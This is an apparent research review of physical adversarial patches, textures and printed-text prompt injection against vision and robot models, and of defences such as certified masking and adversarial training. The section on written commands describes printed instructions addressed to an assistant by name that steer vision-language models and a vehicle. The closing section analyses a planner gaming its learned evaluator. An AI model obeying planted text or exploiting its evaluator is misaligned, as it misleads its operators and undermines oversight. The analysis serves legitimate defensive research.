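Networks that learn the same task from similar pictures often develop similar features, the lists of numbers they compute from a picture before producing an answer. A pattern that badly distorts one network's features may therefore distort another's. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested how similar the features of two vision-language-action robot policies were. They ran the same images through both policies and fitted a single linear map from one policy's features to the other's. The map accounted for about 65% of the variance.

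From this they derived a lower bound on transfer. Let *A* be the linear map, and suppose that the patch changes the part the map misses by at most ε. Then

|Δ*g*| ≥ σ|Δ*z*| − ε

Here Δ*z* is the change the patch causes in the surrogate's features, Δ*g* is the change in the target's, and σ is the smallest factor by which *A* can stretch any change. If σ is reasonably large, a big enough change in the surrogate's features must also change the target's. But σ may well be close to zero, because that only requires one direction in which the surrogate's features can change with little effect on the target's. Even a change in the target's features doesn't guarantee a wrong action.

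The experiments by Lu, Yu and colleagues are better evidence. Policies that had not been used to make the patch completed 61.5% of their tasks when attacked with the full method, compared with 97% without a patch. When the researchers removed the part of the search that distorts features, the rate rose to 85.8%. Removing any one of the three other main components changed the 61.5% rate by two percentage points or less.

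*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) offers a similar explanation for a patch aimed at infrared cameras. The search pushes a picture's features away from those of ordinary pictures of people, but not towards any particular object. In the published examples, OpenAI's CLIP labels people as zebras, giraffes and a frisbee. The patch also works on EVA-CLIP, which differs in size and training data.

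Gradients give another way to think about transfer. If two models' gradients point in similar directions, a change that helps against one also helps against the other. The linear toy model for views can be reused here, with a model in place of each view, so that ρ is now the cosine between two models' gradients and *m* is still the rise in score that an attack needs. An attacker who knows *k* models and makes the shortest change that works on all of them raises an unseen model's score by

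*m* × *k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

With one known model, this is only ρ times what the attacker needs. A larger change can make up the shortfall. To work on the unseen model, the change has to be

√((1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) / *k*) / ρ

times as long as one built from that model's own gradient.

| Known models | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 times | 10 times | 4 times |
| 2 | 14.5 times | 7.4 times | 3.2 times |
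| 4 | 10.7 times | 5.7 times | 2.6 times |
| 10 | 7.6 times | 4.4 times | 2.3 times |
| No limit | 4.5 times | 3.2 times | 2.0 times |

Most of the gain comes from the first few models. The table also suggests that a physical attacker has an advantage over a digital one who must keep changes invisible, because someone printing a bold patch can often make a change five times larger, up to the limit of the available colours.

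Coarse patterns might also raise ρ. The effect of fine detail depends on how a particular network weighs neighbouring pixels, while two networks are more likely to respond alike to a large shape or a patch of fur. There is little direct evidence for this. The smoothness penalty in Liu and colleagues' car camouflage raised success by about the same amount against the detectors it was designed to fool and against unfamiliar ones, so it didn't specifically improve transfer.

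Physical limits can also work against transfer. A digital attacker can use different pixels to fool different networks, whereas a texture has to fool every network with the same limited surface. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes conflicts between models worse. In their physical pipeline, their own method beat four methods that digital attackers use to combine several models. One of the four reserves parts of the picture for particular models, which leaves even fewer usable values on a texture.

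### Averaging over models as well as views

The extension of EOT is short to write down. With *m* now standing for a model drawn from a set and *P*ₘ for its probabilities, the attacker maximises

E[log *P*ₘ(*y* | *t*(*x′*))], with *t* drawn from the views and *m* from the models

Brown and colleagues had already done this with their toaster patch. The difficulty is in choosing the models and in combining gradients that disagree.

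Liu and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the gradients of every pair of object detectors in a pool. They chose the two least similar detectors, then repeatedly added the one least similar to its closest match among those already chosen. This gave them two convolutional networks, YOLOv3 and ConvNeXt, which slide small filters over the picture, and two vision transformers, Swin-T and ViTDet, which cut the picture into tiles and compare the tiles with one another.

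Their objective has two parts besides smoothness. The first lowers the detector's confidence in any box that overlaps the car, whatever the box's label. The second lowers the average of the features inside the car's outline and flattens their peaks, so that the car stands out less inside the network.

The program divides the texture into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and adjusts the models' gradients in each block so that they are perpendicular and equally long. It then adds them, giving more weight to models that are still hard to fool. If model A's gradient has length 10, model B's has length 1, and they point 120 degrees apart, a step along their plain sum raises A's objective by 95 units and lowers B's by 4. With the published adjustment and equal weights, the step raises both, A's by 68 units and B's by 3.

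The next table gives results in simulation. Each figure is the share of pictures in which a detector's confidence in the car fell below 50%.

| Version | Four attacked detectors | Unseen convolutional | Unseen transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.0% |
| Without lowering confidence | 40.7% | 41.7% | 47.0% |
| Without flattening features | 57.9% | 68.8% | 64.9% |
| Without random blanking of the texture | 70.0% | 75.9% | 73.4% |
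| Gradients combined over the whole texture at once | 62.9% | 71.0% | 73.7% |

Liu and colleagues read the third row as evidence that disturbing features makes the attack transfer to other models. But removing the feature disturbance weakened the attack most on the attacked detectors, by 19 points, compared with 13 and 15 on the unseen ones. Disturbing features strengthened the attack on all the detectors, so the result doesn't show that it helps transfer in particular.

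Oddly, the texture worked better on detectors it was not optimised against, probably because the selection rule picks the most unusual detectors in the pool to attack and leaves the more typical ones for testing. Attacks built on different models should transfer more easily to typical ones. An earlier version built on only Swin-T and YOLOv3 had the same pattern. Average precision fell from 93.8 to 41.5 on Swin-T, but from 80.7 to 16.6 on DINO and from 89.8 to 21.8 on Cascade R-CNN, neither of which was used to build it. Although the texture was never optimised against the unseen detectors, computing the similarities required gradients from every detector in the pool, including the unseen ones, and an attacker couldn't get those gradients from a secret product.

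The choice of surrogate models mattered more than their number. Attacks built on two closely related detectors, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, transferred far worse than attacks built on pairs with different designs. Adding a third and a fourth model each improved transfer, but a fifth barely helped, roughly as the toy model predicts.

Transfer between tasks was weaker. The texture built on two detectors hardly affected SAN, a model that labels every pixel. SAN's overlap with the car's true outline fell only from 84.4% to 80.4%. When Liu and colleagues built the texture using KNet, another pixel-labelling model, in place of YOLOv3, SAN's overlap fell to 63.2%, but the attack on detectors became slightly weaker.

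On the 1:18 model car, the printed texture succeeded 65.7% of the time on detectors the attacker knew, 72.8% on unseen convolutional detectors and 70.6% on unseen transformers. These rates were 9 to 11 percentage points lower than in simulation. Printing and photographing therefore reduced success by about the same amount whether or not the attacker knew the model. This suggests that making an attack work on unseen models and making it survive printing and photographing are separate problems.

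This is the strongest evidence that an attacker can average over unknown models, but the detectors were all public research models, and the texture covered most of a car. Wang and colleagues tested cars that had private models, their own cameras and unknown training data, and they altered only one sign.

### Old patterns, new detectors

Patterns built for older models can stop working on newer ones. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, tested this while gathering pictures for another purpose. One of their sources shows people wearing T-shirts with adversarial patches from earlier work. Eleven current detectors and vision-language models found the person in 95% to 100% of the 41 test pictures, so Liang and colleagues treated the shirts as ordinary clothing.

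They then built a new patch for each of the eleven models, with full access to its weights, and pasted it onto people in photographs without ever printing it. To exclude errors caused simply by covering the chest, they scored only pictures in which the model still found the person when a plain grey square replaced the patch. The patches succeeded in 18% to 78% of these pictures on the six detectors and 9% to 58% on the five vision-language models, and neither family was clearly safer.

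Unlike detectors, the vision-language models take a written request for a bounding box, and the patches' success varied with its wording. An attacker who prints a patch for such a system therefore has to guess the wording as well as the model. The patch for MiniCPM-V 4.6 succeeded 9% of the time with the wording it was built on and 43% with another. For InternVL3-2B, rewording cut success from 58% to 28%.

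### Robots that take written instructions

Several groups have tested printed patches against real robot arms. The largest trial is in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026). The experimenters stood an 18-centimetre printed patch facing the overhead camera in the workspace of an arm running the policy OpenVLA-7B. Task success fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials in each condition. The camera didn't move, so the trial barely tested changes in viewpoint.

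*Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) sets a harder goal, making the arm pick up a watch when the instruction names a toy bee. A printed patch on the wall did this in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for an older method, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In a separate test of transfer between variants of another policy, InstructVLA, the best patches succeeded in 8% to 12% of cases. Attacks that steer a robot towards one chosen object seem to transfer much less well than attacks that only make it fail.

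In the 2026 paper *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a Franka arm putting a slice of bread in a basket stopped when the experimenters moved a printed patch into view, carried on when they took it away, and stopped again when they brought it back. The paper reports black-box success rates of 79% and 86%, but by the same measure the robot counted as failing 23.5% of the time with no patch and 39.5% with an unoptimised patch. The 79% is for what the paper calls physical patches, a label that doesn't always mean a printed object. In Lu, Yu and colleagues' results, "physical" marks patches built on a policy trained on recordings of real robots, but the tests ran in a simulator.

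Each real-arm test used a single policy, so these trials measure how well a patch works when seen through a camera. The systematic work on policies the attacker has not seen has been in simulation. Lu, Yu and colleagues built a patch on one version of OpenVLA and tried it on OpenVLA-OFT, a faster, closely related model with a different training recipe. Task success fell from 98% to 6% on a version trained on all four sets of benchmark tasks, and from 97% to 44% on versions trained on one set each.

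In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) optimised a patch on one robot policy, FastWAM, to distort the features from which that policy computes its movements. They rendered the patch in the correct perspective for both of the robot's cameras. The patch was 25 centimetres across and lay under the object the robot had to pick up. It cut a different policy's task success from 99% to about 37%, while a patch of random colours left success at 92%. On LaWAM, a less closely related policy, the same method left success at 81%. The attacker can move the same print under another object to disrupt the handling of that object instead.

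The random-colour control is worth copying. On FastWAM, an unoptimised random patch in the same place cut the policy's success rate from 95.5% to 62.3%, and the best adversarial patch cut it to 32.5%. More than half of the adversarial patch's apparent effect therefore came from putting something strange under the object. On LaWAM, the random patch lowered success by only 7 points, so sensitivity to clutter evidently differs a great deal between policies.

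### Words written on paper

An attacker can avoid the problem of unknown weights by writing an instruction in plain English. In 2021, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues showed that a CLIP-style model can label an object according to text in the picture instead of the object itself, as Liang and colleagues recount. Later work moved from labels to commands. SceneTAP (2024) used a planner to choose words, lettering and a position that would look natural in a scene, and the words still misled vision-language models after being printed and photographed. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* reports that optimised light can also mislead such models in real scenes. It describes its attack as the first physically deployable one against them, but that claim is hard to accept without qualification given SceneTAP's results.

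Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, assumed an attacker who knows only the assistant's name. They first tested four assistants, each told that its name was Nova and asked to count the stoplights in a picture. When the picture also contained an instruction to answer "No", two of the four complied. None complied when the instruction was addressed to Bob, and all four did when it was addressed to Nova.

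They then had a language model write about 100 such commands. They pasted each one onto a common object, such as a paper bag, at random places and sizes in pictures of a scene. An open model tried to read the words back, and they kept the command it read most accurately. To decide where to put the bag, they used CLIP to find the parts of the scene that draw most of a model's attention. None of these steps uses gradients from the target model.

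For the physical test, they placed printed commands in front of a small ground vehicle whose camera sent pictures to one of six models for navigation. An attack succeeded if the commanded word appeared in the model's answer, and success rates ranged from 80% to 98%. The next table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the six models as conditions changed, along with ten volunteers' average rating of the words' legibility (5 is clearest).

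| Condition | Success across six models | Legibility to people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 81% to 99% | 5 |
| 3 metres | 50% to 89% | 4 |
| 4 metres | 36% to 71% | 3 |
| 5 metres | 5% to 36% | 2 |
| 20 degrees | 67% to 99% | 5 |
| 45 degrees | 53% to 82% | 4 |
| 60 degrees | 3% to 31% | 3 |
| Night | 55% to 97% | 3 |

Ling and colleagues' claim that the attack is highly robust to viewpoint holds up to about 45 degrees but clearly fails at 60. In their simulator, four of the six models still followed the words more than half the time at 60 degrees, so the simulation overestimated the attack. People rated the words equally legible at night, at 4 metres and at 60 degrees, but the models responded very differently across these conditions, so legibility to a person is only a rough guide to whether the attack will work. A steep angle weakens the attack on these models more than dim light does.

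The scoring rule could count a "stop" that the printed words did not cause, since "stop" was also one of the vehicle's permitted actions and the results include no run without those words. This is a small worry, because the rates at 5 metres and 60 degrees could not have fallen so low if the models had often produced the word unprompted.

Written commands transfer between models because the models can read, an ability their makers want, whereas patches rely on two networks sharing a weakness. In the simulated tests, success was above 70% for most of the ten models. The main exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku, at 16% to 35%, and Ling and colleagues suggest that it is worse at reading text in pictures. Translating the command from English into Chinese lowered success from 95% to 88% on GPT-4o and from 92% to 12% on a Llama model. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier. Later ones may read better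 and also follow stray instructions less, so these figures may not hold for them.

Gradient searches may be finding a crude form of the same thing. Liang and colleagues thought their patches for vision-language models contained shapes resembling text, while those for detectors had fine, busy patterns. They judged this by eye and didn't test whether the models were reading the shapes as text.

### What a blind test would need

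Most of this evidence comes either from computer tests against models the attacker had not seen or from tests of real objects against models the attacker had access to. Liu and colleagues tested a real object, a toy car, against unseen models, but these were public detectors. Wang and colleagues' road tests also used real objects against unseen models, but covered only five sign-reading functions.

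A blind test would separate the people who design attacks from the people who know the targets. An organiser would collect models and finished products without naming them. Attackers would submit printable files and mounting instructions by a fixed date, using any surrogates they liked, and would get no feedback. The organiser would then print everything on the same equipment and photograph it at distances, angles and light levels chosen in advance. The organiser should test written commands under the same rules. A separate round could allow attackers a fixed number of attempts on the product, since anyone can buy a car and try signs on it.

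Besides the usual controls, each target needs a pattern that the organiser builds with the target's own weights. If that pattern works in print and the attackers' entries don't, the product is protected by the attackers' ignorance of the model. If it fails too, the protection comes from the printing, the camera or the surrounding software, and the test gives little evidence about transfer.

Repeat runs on Wang and colleagues' cars gave identical results, which suggests that the number of targets matters more than the number of photographs. An attack that failed on 20 unrelated models could still work on up to about 14% of models like them, and a manufacturer that sells millions of cars with the same model needs to know whether that model is one of them.

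## Whether defenders can close off what a physical attacker can do

Physical attacks may be easier to defend against than digital ones, because a patch alters only a small part of the picture, while a digital attacker can change every pixel.

The attacker still has the easier job in one respect. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to break a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can work. A physical attacker needs only one object that fools the model in most viewing conditions, so the defender has to rule out every object the attacker could make. Nobody can test them all, because the number of possible designs for a patch covering 2% of a picture has thousands of digits.

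A patch has far fewer possible positions than possible designs. A 32-by-32-pixel patch can go in 37,249 places in a 224-by-224 image, few enough for a computer to check them all. If the defender can cover the patch wherever it is, its design no longer matters. The best guarantees against patches depend on this, but researchers tried simpler defences first.

### Random changes to the input

Attacks built for one exact picture often fail when the picture changes, so several groups proposed changing every picture at random before classifying it. Xie and colleagues enlarged each picture from 299 pixels across to a random size of up to 330, then placed it at a random position in a slightly larger black frame. That gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. They tested attacks designed to work on a few fixed combinations, and the strongest cut the Inception v3 classifier's accuracy to 32.8%.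 They thought an attack on the full range would be "computationally impossible".

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke the defence with EOT, which needs only a few random versions of the picture at each step, not every combination. The attack cut accuracy from 32.8% to zero without changing any pixel value by more than about 8 steps out of 255. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten, and every picture got the attacker's chosen label.

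"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" broke a defence that cropped and rescaled pictures, which is close to what Luo and colleagues had proposed in 2015. An attacker who optimises over the whole range of possible crops doesn't need to know which one will be used. JPEG compression was harder to attack because its rounding gives no useful gradient. The attack therefore compressed the picture as usual when computing the label, but treated compression as leaving the picture unchanged when computing the gradient. Of the nine defences the paper examined from one 2018 conference, seven worked mainly by making gradients useless to the attacker. The new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

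Random changes to the image are a weak defence. Like ordinary variation in viewing conditions, they stop an attack that ignores them, but an attacker who knows their range can average over them. A physical attacker already has to average over viewing conditions, and Xie and colleagues' enlargement of up to 10% lies within the range of sizes that the original EOT paper had already used for flat pictures. In the toy model of views, extra variation makes the required change larger, but only by a limited factor if the gradients share a common component.

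Researchers can also mistake a failed attack for a strong defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed five warning signs that a defence may only be hiding its gradients, such as a random search finding adversarial examples that a gradient search misses, or a larger budget not helping the attacker. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that people had begun to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound, even though the signs don't cover every way of hiding a gradient. Randomised defences still appear, such as *STRAP-ViT* (2026), which applies random transformations to a vision transformer's tiles to stop patches. Any such defence should be judged by its accuracy against an attacker who averages over the transformations.

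One kind of noise does come with a proof. In randomised smoothing, which Yan and Yin (2025) describe in their survey *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, the program adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent label. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the top label has a probability of at least *p*₁ and every other label has at most *p*₂. Then no change to the picture shorter than

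*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares.

With pixel values from 0 to 1, noise of 0.5, and probabilities of 90% and 10%, *R* is about 0.64. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and moving each by half the range gives a change of length 27.7, about 43 times the limit of the guarantee. Smoothing protects against faint changes spread over a picture, whereas a patch makes large changes in a small area.

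### Training on attacks

Adversarial training is the main defence that survived Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's tests. At each training step, the program searches for the most damaging change it can make to a picture within a budget, which usually allows a small change to every pixel. It then trains the network to label the altered picture correctly.

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested whether this adversarial training also protects against Sharif and colleagues' eyeglass frames and Eykholt and colleagues' stickers. They added both to images digitally and tried to cause any wrong label, not a particular one. On faces, the most resistant adversarially trained network scored below 40% against strong attacks. It scored below 70% on unaltered faces, compared with 98.9% for an ordinary network. Randomised smoothing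 did worse, with accuracy under 20% and often close to zero. On 40 images of stop signs, the best adversarially trained network stayed below 50% against strong attacks, while smoothing reached slightly over 60%.

Wu and colleagues considered two explanations for why training on small changes to the whole picture fails to protect a network from physical attacks. Such changes might be too hard to learn from, or they might be the wrong changes to train on. The results favour the second. A face network trained on changes of up to 16 steps kept 73.6% accuracy against whole-picture changes of 8 steps, which cut an ordinary network's accuracy to zero. The training worked against the kind of change it used, but it never exposed the network to a few hundred pixels that can take any value.

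They therefore trained networks on adversarial rectangles. The program slides a grey rectangle over the picture to find where it does the most harm, then optimises its colours there. The rectangle covered about 10% of a face picture or 5% of a sign picture. Against strong sticker attacks, the new network labelled over 90% of the stop signs correctly. It scored about 95% on clean pictures of 16 kinds of sign, compared with 98.7% for an ordinary network. The face network resisted the glasses much better than conventional networks, although glasses aren't rectangular, and it held up against patches covering 20% of the picture.

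Wu and colleagues regard these figures as a lower bound on resistance to attacks with real objects, because their simulated attacker didn't have to cope with printing or changes in viewpoint. That holds only for the searches they ran. A better search could find patterns that theirs missed, just as Uesato and colleagues found attacks on digital defences that earlier searches had missed. The networks also had to distinguish only 10 faces or 16 kinds of sign.

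### How two rounds of masks guarantee a label

A certified defence proves that no attack within stated limits can change the label of a given picture, so a better search within those limits would not find one. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) does this by covering parts of the picture with blank masks, and it works with any classifier. Its guarantee covers patches with any pattern in any position, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, but the defender has to assume a maximum patch size.

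The program builds a set of masks such that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask hides all of it. It classifies the picture once under each mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. If the picture contains a patch, the labels usually disagree, because the mask that hides the patch gives the right label while the attacker may control the others. The right label can easily be in the minority, in which case a majority vote would fail.

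In the second round, the program takes each mask whose label differs from the most common one, keeps it in place and adds every mask in the set in turn. If all the resulting labels match the one that mask gave on its own, the program returns that label. Otherwise, it discards it. If it discards all the differing labels, it returns the most common one.

For example, a picture of a stop sign can be simplified to a strip of ten cells, with the attacker's patch on cells 5 and 6. Three masks are enough to hide a two-cell patch in any position: A hides cells 1 to 4, B hides 4 to 7 and C hides 7 to 10. Only B hides this patch, and the program outputs "stop" under it. Suppose the attacker gets "yield" under A and "speed limit" under C, and the program breaks the three-way tie by treating "speed limit" as the most common label.

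| First mask | Patch hidden | Label | Labels after adding A, B and C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | yield | yield, stop, yield | discarded |
| B | yes | stop | stop, stop, stop | returned |
| C | no | speed limit | not needed | not returned |

The attacker can't keep the label "yield" with any pattern on the patch, because adding B to A hides the patch and brings back "stop".

The guarantee needs one condition, that the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. The program can then return a label in only three ways:

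- All the labels in the first round agree. One of them comes from the mask that hides the patch and is right, so they all are.
- A dissenting label survives the second round. One of the added masks hides the patch, so one of the agreeing labels is right, and again they all are.
- The program falls back on the most common label. If that label were wrong, the right one would have been a dissenter, and it would have survived the second round because every pair containing its mask hides the patch. The program would already have returned it.

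The condition can be hard to meet. In the strip, A and C together leave only cells 5 and 6 visible, so the classifier has to recognise a stop sign from two of the ten cells.

Xiang and colleagues use 36 masks on real pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. For a patch of 32 by 32, their formula gives masks of 64 by 64, so two masks hide up to 16% of the picture.

### What the guarantees amount to

Xiang and colleagues report clean accuracy, which is accuracy on ordinary pictures, and certified accuracy, which is the share of test pictures that meet the condition. No attacker within the limits can push accuracy below the certified figure. The team's best version, a vision transformer tested on ImageNet, had these results against one square patch placed anywhere in the picture.

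| Share of picture covered | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 59.0% |
| 8% | 46.1% |
| 25% | 20.5% |

Clean accuracy at 2% was 83.9%, less than a point below the undefended network. The best earlier certified defence reached 54.6% clean and 26.0% certified accuracy. The gap between 83.9% clean and 62.1% certified accuracy represents about 22% of pictures, which the network labels correctly when clean but without a guarantee, so an attacker may or may not succeed on them.

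How well the defence works depends a good deal on the limits on patch size, shape and number. In a test on 500 pictures, allowing a patch covering 1% of the picture to be any rectangle, instead of only a square, cut certified accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8%. Two patches of 1% each brought it to 45.8%, compared with 63.2% for a single patch of 2%. With several patches, the program has to try combinations of masks. Four patches would take 58,905 combinations of the 36 masks in the first round alone. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers, which sit in separate places on the sign, are therefore a harder case than their total area suggests.

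The method is also slow, taking 672 milliseconds per picture with 36 masks. A faster setting took 79 milliseconds but certified only 44.3% of pictures. Xiang and colleagues suggest running it on only some video frames.

Later work has tried to improve both speed and accuracy. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still named PatchCleanser as the best certified defence for single-label classifiers, and extended its masks to multi-label classifiers. In *CertMask* (2025), Lyu, Lin and colleagues claim a much larger improvement, with 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image, using a single round of masks.

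Lyu and colleagues prove that at least *k* of their masks hide any allowed patch, but they don't prove that the vote that follows gives the right label. If the labels disagree and one appears exactly *k* times, the program returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the most common one. Suppose there are ten masks, *k* is 2, and the correct label is "stop". Two masks hide the whole patch and give "stop". A third hides most of the patch and also gives "stop", while the other seven give "yield". Because "stop" appears three times instead of exactly two, the program returns the most common label, "yield".

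Their own results add to the doubt. In a test with a 3% patch, certified accuracy was highest, at 78.6%, when only one mask hid each position, which is when the vote has the least evidence. The figures look more like the share of pictures that the network gets right under every single mask, which is enough to detect an attack but not to recover the label.

Detecting a patch is easier to certify than classifying the image correctly despite it, and figures for the two are easily confused. Minority Reports, a 2020 defence by McCoyd and colleagues, also slides a mask over the picture, but it just raises an alarm if it finds signs of a patch. Xiang and colleagues measured its certified accuracy at up to 74.3% for a 2% patch, though at the same clean accuracy as PatchCleanser it was about 60%. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports 70.1% with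 a vision transformer and 73.6% with another network, compared with 64.9% and 57.8% for the best older methods it tested.

Certified accuracy is also an average over labelled test pictures. Checking the condition requires the true label and a clean picture, which a car on the road doesn't have. *MRCert* (2026) addresses part of this gap by trying to certify pictures after deployment, when they may already contain a patch.

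### Attacks outside the certificates

Patch certificates allow for an attacker who can use any colours, including ones that can't be printed, and who needs the pattern to work from only one viewpoint, so real patches should do worse than the certificates assume. But many of the physical attacks in earlier sections don't use a small patch, and neither patch certificates nor randomised smoothing's guarantee for faint changes covers them.

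| Attack | Why a patch certificate doesn't apply |
|---|---|
| Textured turtle, wrapped car, patterned clothes | masks that hide the whole pattern also hide the object |
| Eyeglass frames | the masks would have to hide a band across the eyes, and perhaps too much of the face |
| Dots on the lens | six separate spots would need correct labels under every set of twelve masks |
| Unusual pose | nothing has been added to the picture, so there is nothing to hide |
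| Projected light or shadow | the change can cover the whole object |
| Written commands | the proof needs one right answer from a fixed list, and a vision-language model gives open answers |

Covering the sheet of paper would remove an attack that relies on written commands. But a vehicle that reads signs has to follow some of the words it sees, so it can't ignore all text.

A certificate covers patches only up to a certain share of the picture, but a printed patch has a fixed size in centimetres. If the program always crops the picture to the sign, the patch's share stays the same as a car approaches. If it uses the whole camera frame, the share doubles each time the distance falls by about 30%, so a patch within the limit at 20 metres can be well over it at 5 metres.

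### Looking for the patch

Many defences without proofs try to find the patch and remove it. *STRAP-ViT* cites several, including Jedi, which locates patches by their entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a region's pixels are. This is a reasonable clue because early printed patches were busy and brightly coloured, but an attacker can design patches that lack it. Sharif and colleagues had already trained eyeglass frames so that a second network would classify them as real designs, and an attacker can run the same search with a patch detector in place of that network.

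Detectors of digital attacks have performed badly even when the attacker made no effort to evade them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that one detector, which measured how an input relates to its neighbours inside the network, missed adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. Adversarial clothing is also hard to detect because a pattern over a whole garment leaves no small region that stands out. Consistent with this, a 2025 paper reports in its title that a single set of adversarial clothes breaks multiple defence methods.

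Detecting an attack does not settle what the product should do next. Xiang and colleagues note that an attacker can make a defence like Minority Reports raise the alarm every time, which is a serious problem for a car with no driver to take over.

### Checking across frames and sensors

A car sees a sign many times, so it can compare one frame with the next. The sign memory that Wang and colleagues found in commercial cars does some of this unintentionally. *Weighted Average Precision* (Li and Velipasalar, 2020) describes a check designed for the purpose. It runs an object detector on each frame and again on a copy with coarser colours, then measures how far the two sets of boxes differ, giving small boxes less weight. It raises an alarm only if the difference stays above a threshold for more frames than the car's tracker needs to drop an object, since the tracker absorbs shorter errors.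 They report 17.76% higher accuracy than checks that score single frames by average precision.

The method assumes that an attack is less stable than a real object when the picture changes slightly. That is true of the tested attacks, which were inserted into recorded driving videos as separate altered frames. It's much less likely to be true of a pattern built with EOT, which survives small changes because the attacker optimised it to. If the pattern hides a pedestrian in both the original frame and the copy with coarser colours, the two results agree and the program doesn't detect the attack. Coarser colours were also among the input changes that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner bypassed in 2018.

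A second sensor is a more independent check. LiDAR doesn't record colour, so a printed pattern that hides a car from a camera doesn't change the car's shape in the LiDAR data. To hide an object from both, an attacker has to change its shape as well as its colours, which is harder but possible. The 3D-printed obstacles of Cao and colleagues fooled LiDAR, and volunteers in special clothing have evaded detectors that combine normal and thermal cameras. In the toy model, two sensors with unrelated gradients increase the required change by only about 41%, provided that one change can influence both. If the attacker can print colours but not alter shapes, no pattern is large enough to fool both sensors.

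The benefit of a second sensor depends on what the car does when the two disagree. Suppose an attack fools each sensor 60% of the time, independently. If the car reacts when either sensor reports an object, an attacker can hide a real object 36% of the time and create a false one 84% of the time. If the car reacts only when both sensors report an object, hiding succeeds 84% of the time and creating a false one 36%. Remembering signs involves the same trade-off, so a designer has to decide whether missing a pedestrian or braking needlessly is worse.

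A second sensor helps least with road signs. LiDAR can detect an octagonal plate beside the road, but the camera may be the only sensor that can read the digits on a speed limit sign. A stored map of speed limits could be used to check the camera's reading, but only on roads where the signs haven't changed since the last survey.

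## What the evidence says about a planner judged by a learned evaluator

The attackers described so far were people outside the system. AI safety researchers also worry that an AI agent could exploit its own learned evaluator, a trained model that its designers use to judge it and whose score it tries to raise. For example, a household robot might get its score from a network that rates how tidy a room is from camera images. Anything that makes the network rate an untidy room highly would raise the robot's score as much as tidying does.

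An agent that could set the camera's pixel values could probably find an error in the learned evaluator easily. A robot has to move real objects in front of the camera, so it can use only errors that persist under real viewing conditions. The dispute is over how much safety this limit provides.

### The planner's objective beside the attacker's

A planner compares possible actions, predicts what each would lead to and takes the one with the highest expected score. Let *R* be the evaluator's score and *o* the observation that its sensors record. The planner picks the action *a* that maximises

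E[*R*(*o*)], over the observations *o* that may follow *a*

The EOT attacker of Athalye and colleagues picks the colouring *x′* that maximises

E[log *P*(*y* | *t*(*x′*))] − λ × (average visible change), over the viewing conditions *t*

The planner and the EOT attacker each make one choice to try to raise a trained network's average output over conditions they don't fully control. The attacker's objective included a λ term that kept the turtle looking like a turtle. The planner's objective has no such term, so the planner isn't penalized for leaving the room looking bizarre unless the evaluator marks it down for that. The EOT attacker also had to accept whatever angles a photographer might choose, whereas a planner's actions can change the viewing conditions. A robot, for example, may be able to turn the camera or stand in front of the lamp.

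Choosing the plan with the highest average score already favours errors that persist across conditions. Suppose all the planner's options are equally good in reality, and the evaluator's error on each has two parts. One part is the same in all conditions and has a standard deviation of 5 points, while the other changes at random with every new view and has a standard deviation of 20 points. If both parts are normally distributed, the highest-scoring plan has the following expected error.

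| Plans compared | Scored from one known view | Averaged over 100 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 points | 8 points |
| 1,000 | 67 points | 17 points |
| 1,000,000 | 100 points | 26 points |

In this example, acting physically removes about three quarters of what the planner could gain from the evaluator's errors. Almost all of the remaining gain comes from persistent errors, which the planner selects without being told to be robust. The size of the reduction depends on the assumed split between persistent and other errors, and a real evaluator's split could be much better or much worse.

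EOT favours persistence more strongly than a planner that averages plain scores does, because EOT uses a logarithm. Of the two designs compared earlier, EOT ranks the one that works moderately well from the front and the side higher, whereas the planner ranks the one that works almost only from the front higher. Such a planner may therefore choose a trick that fails in many conditions, as long as it scores very well in the rest.

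To be worth choosing, the trick also has to score higher than honest work. The turtle fooled its classifier in 82% of photographs, which was a success for the attacker. If a planner gets one point whenever the evaluator reports success, a trick that works 82% of the time loses to an honest plan that works 95% of the time but beats one that works 40% of the time. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks that the agent can't yet do well or where the evaluator gives honest success low marks.

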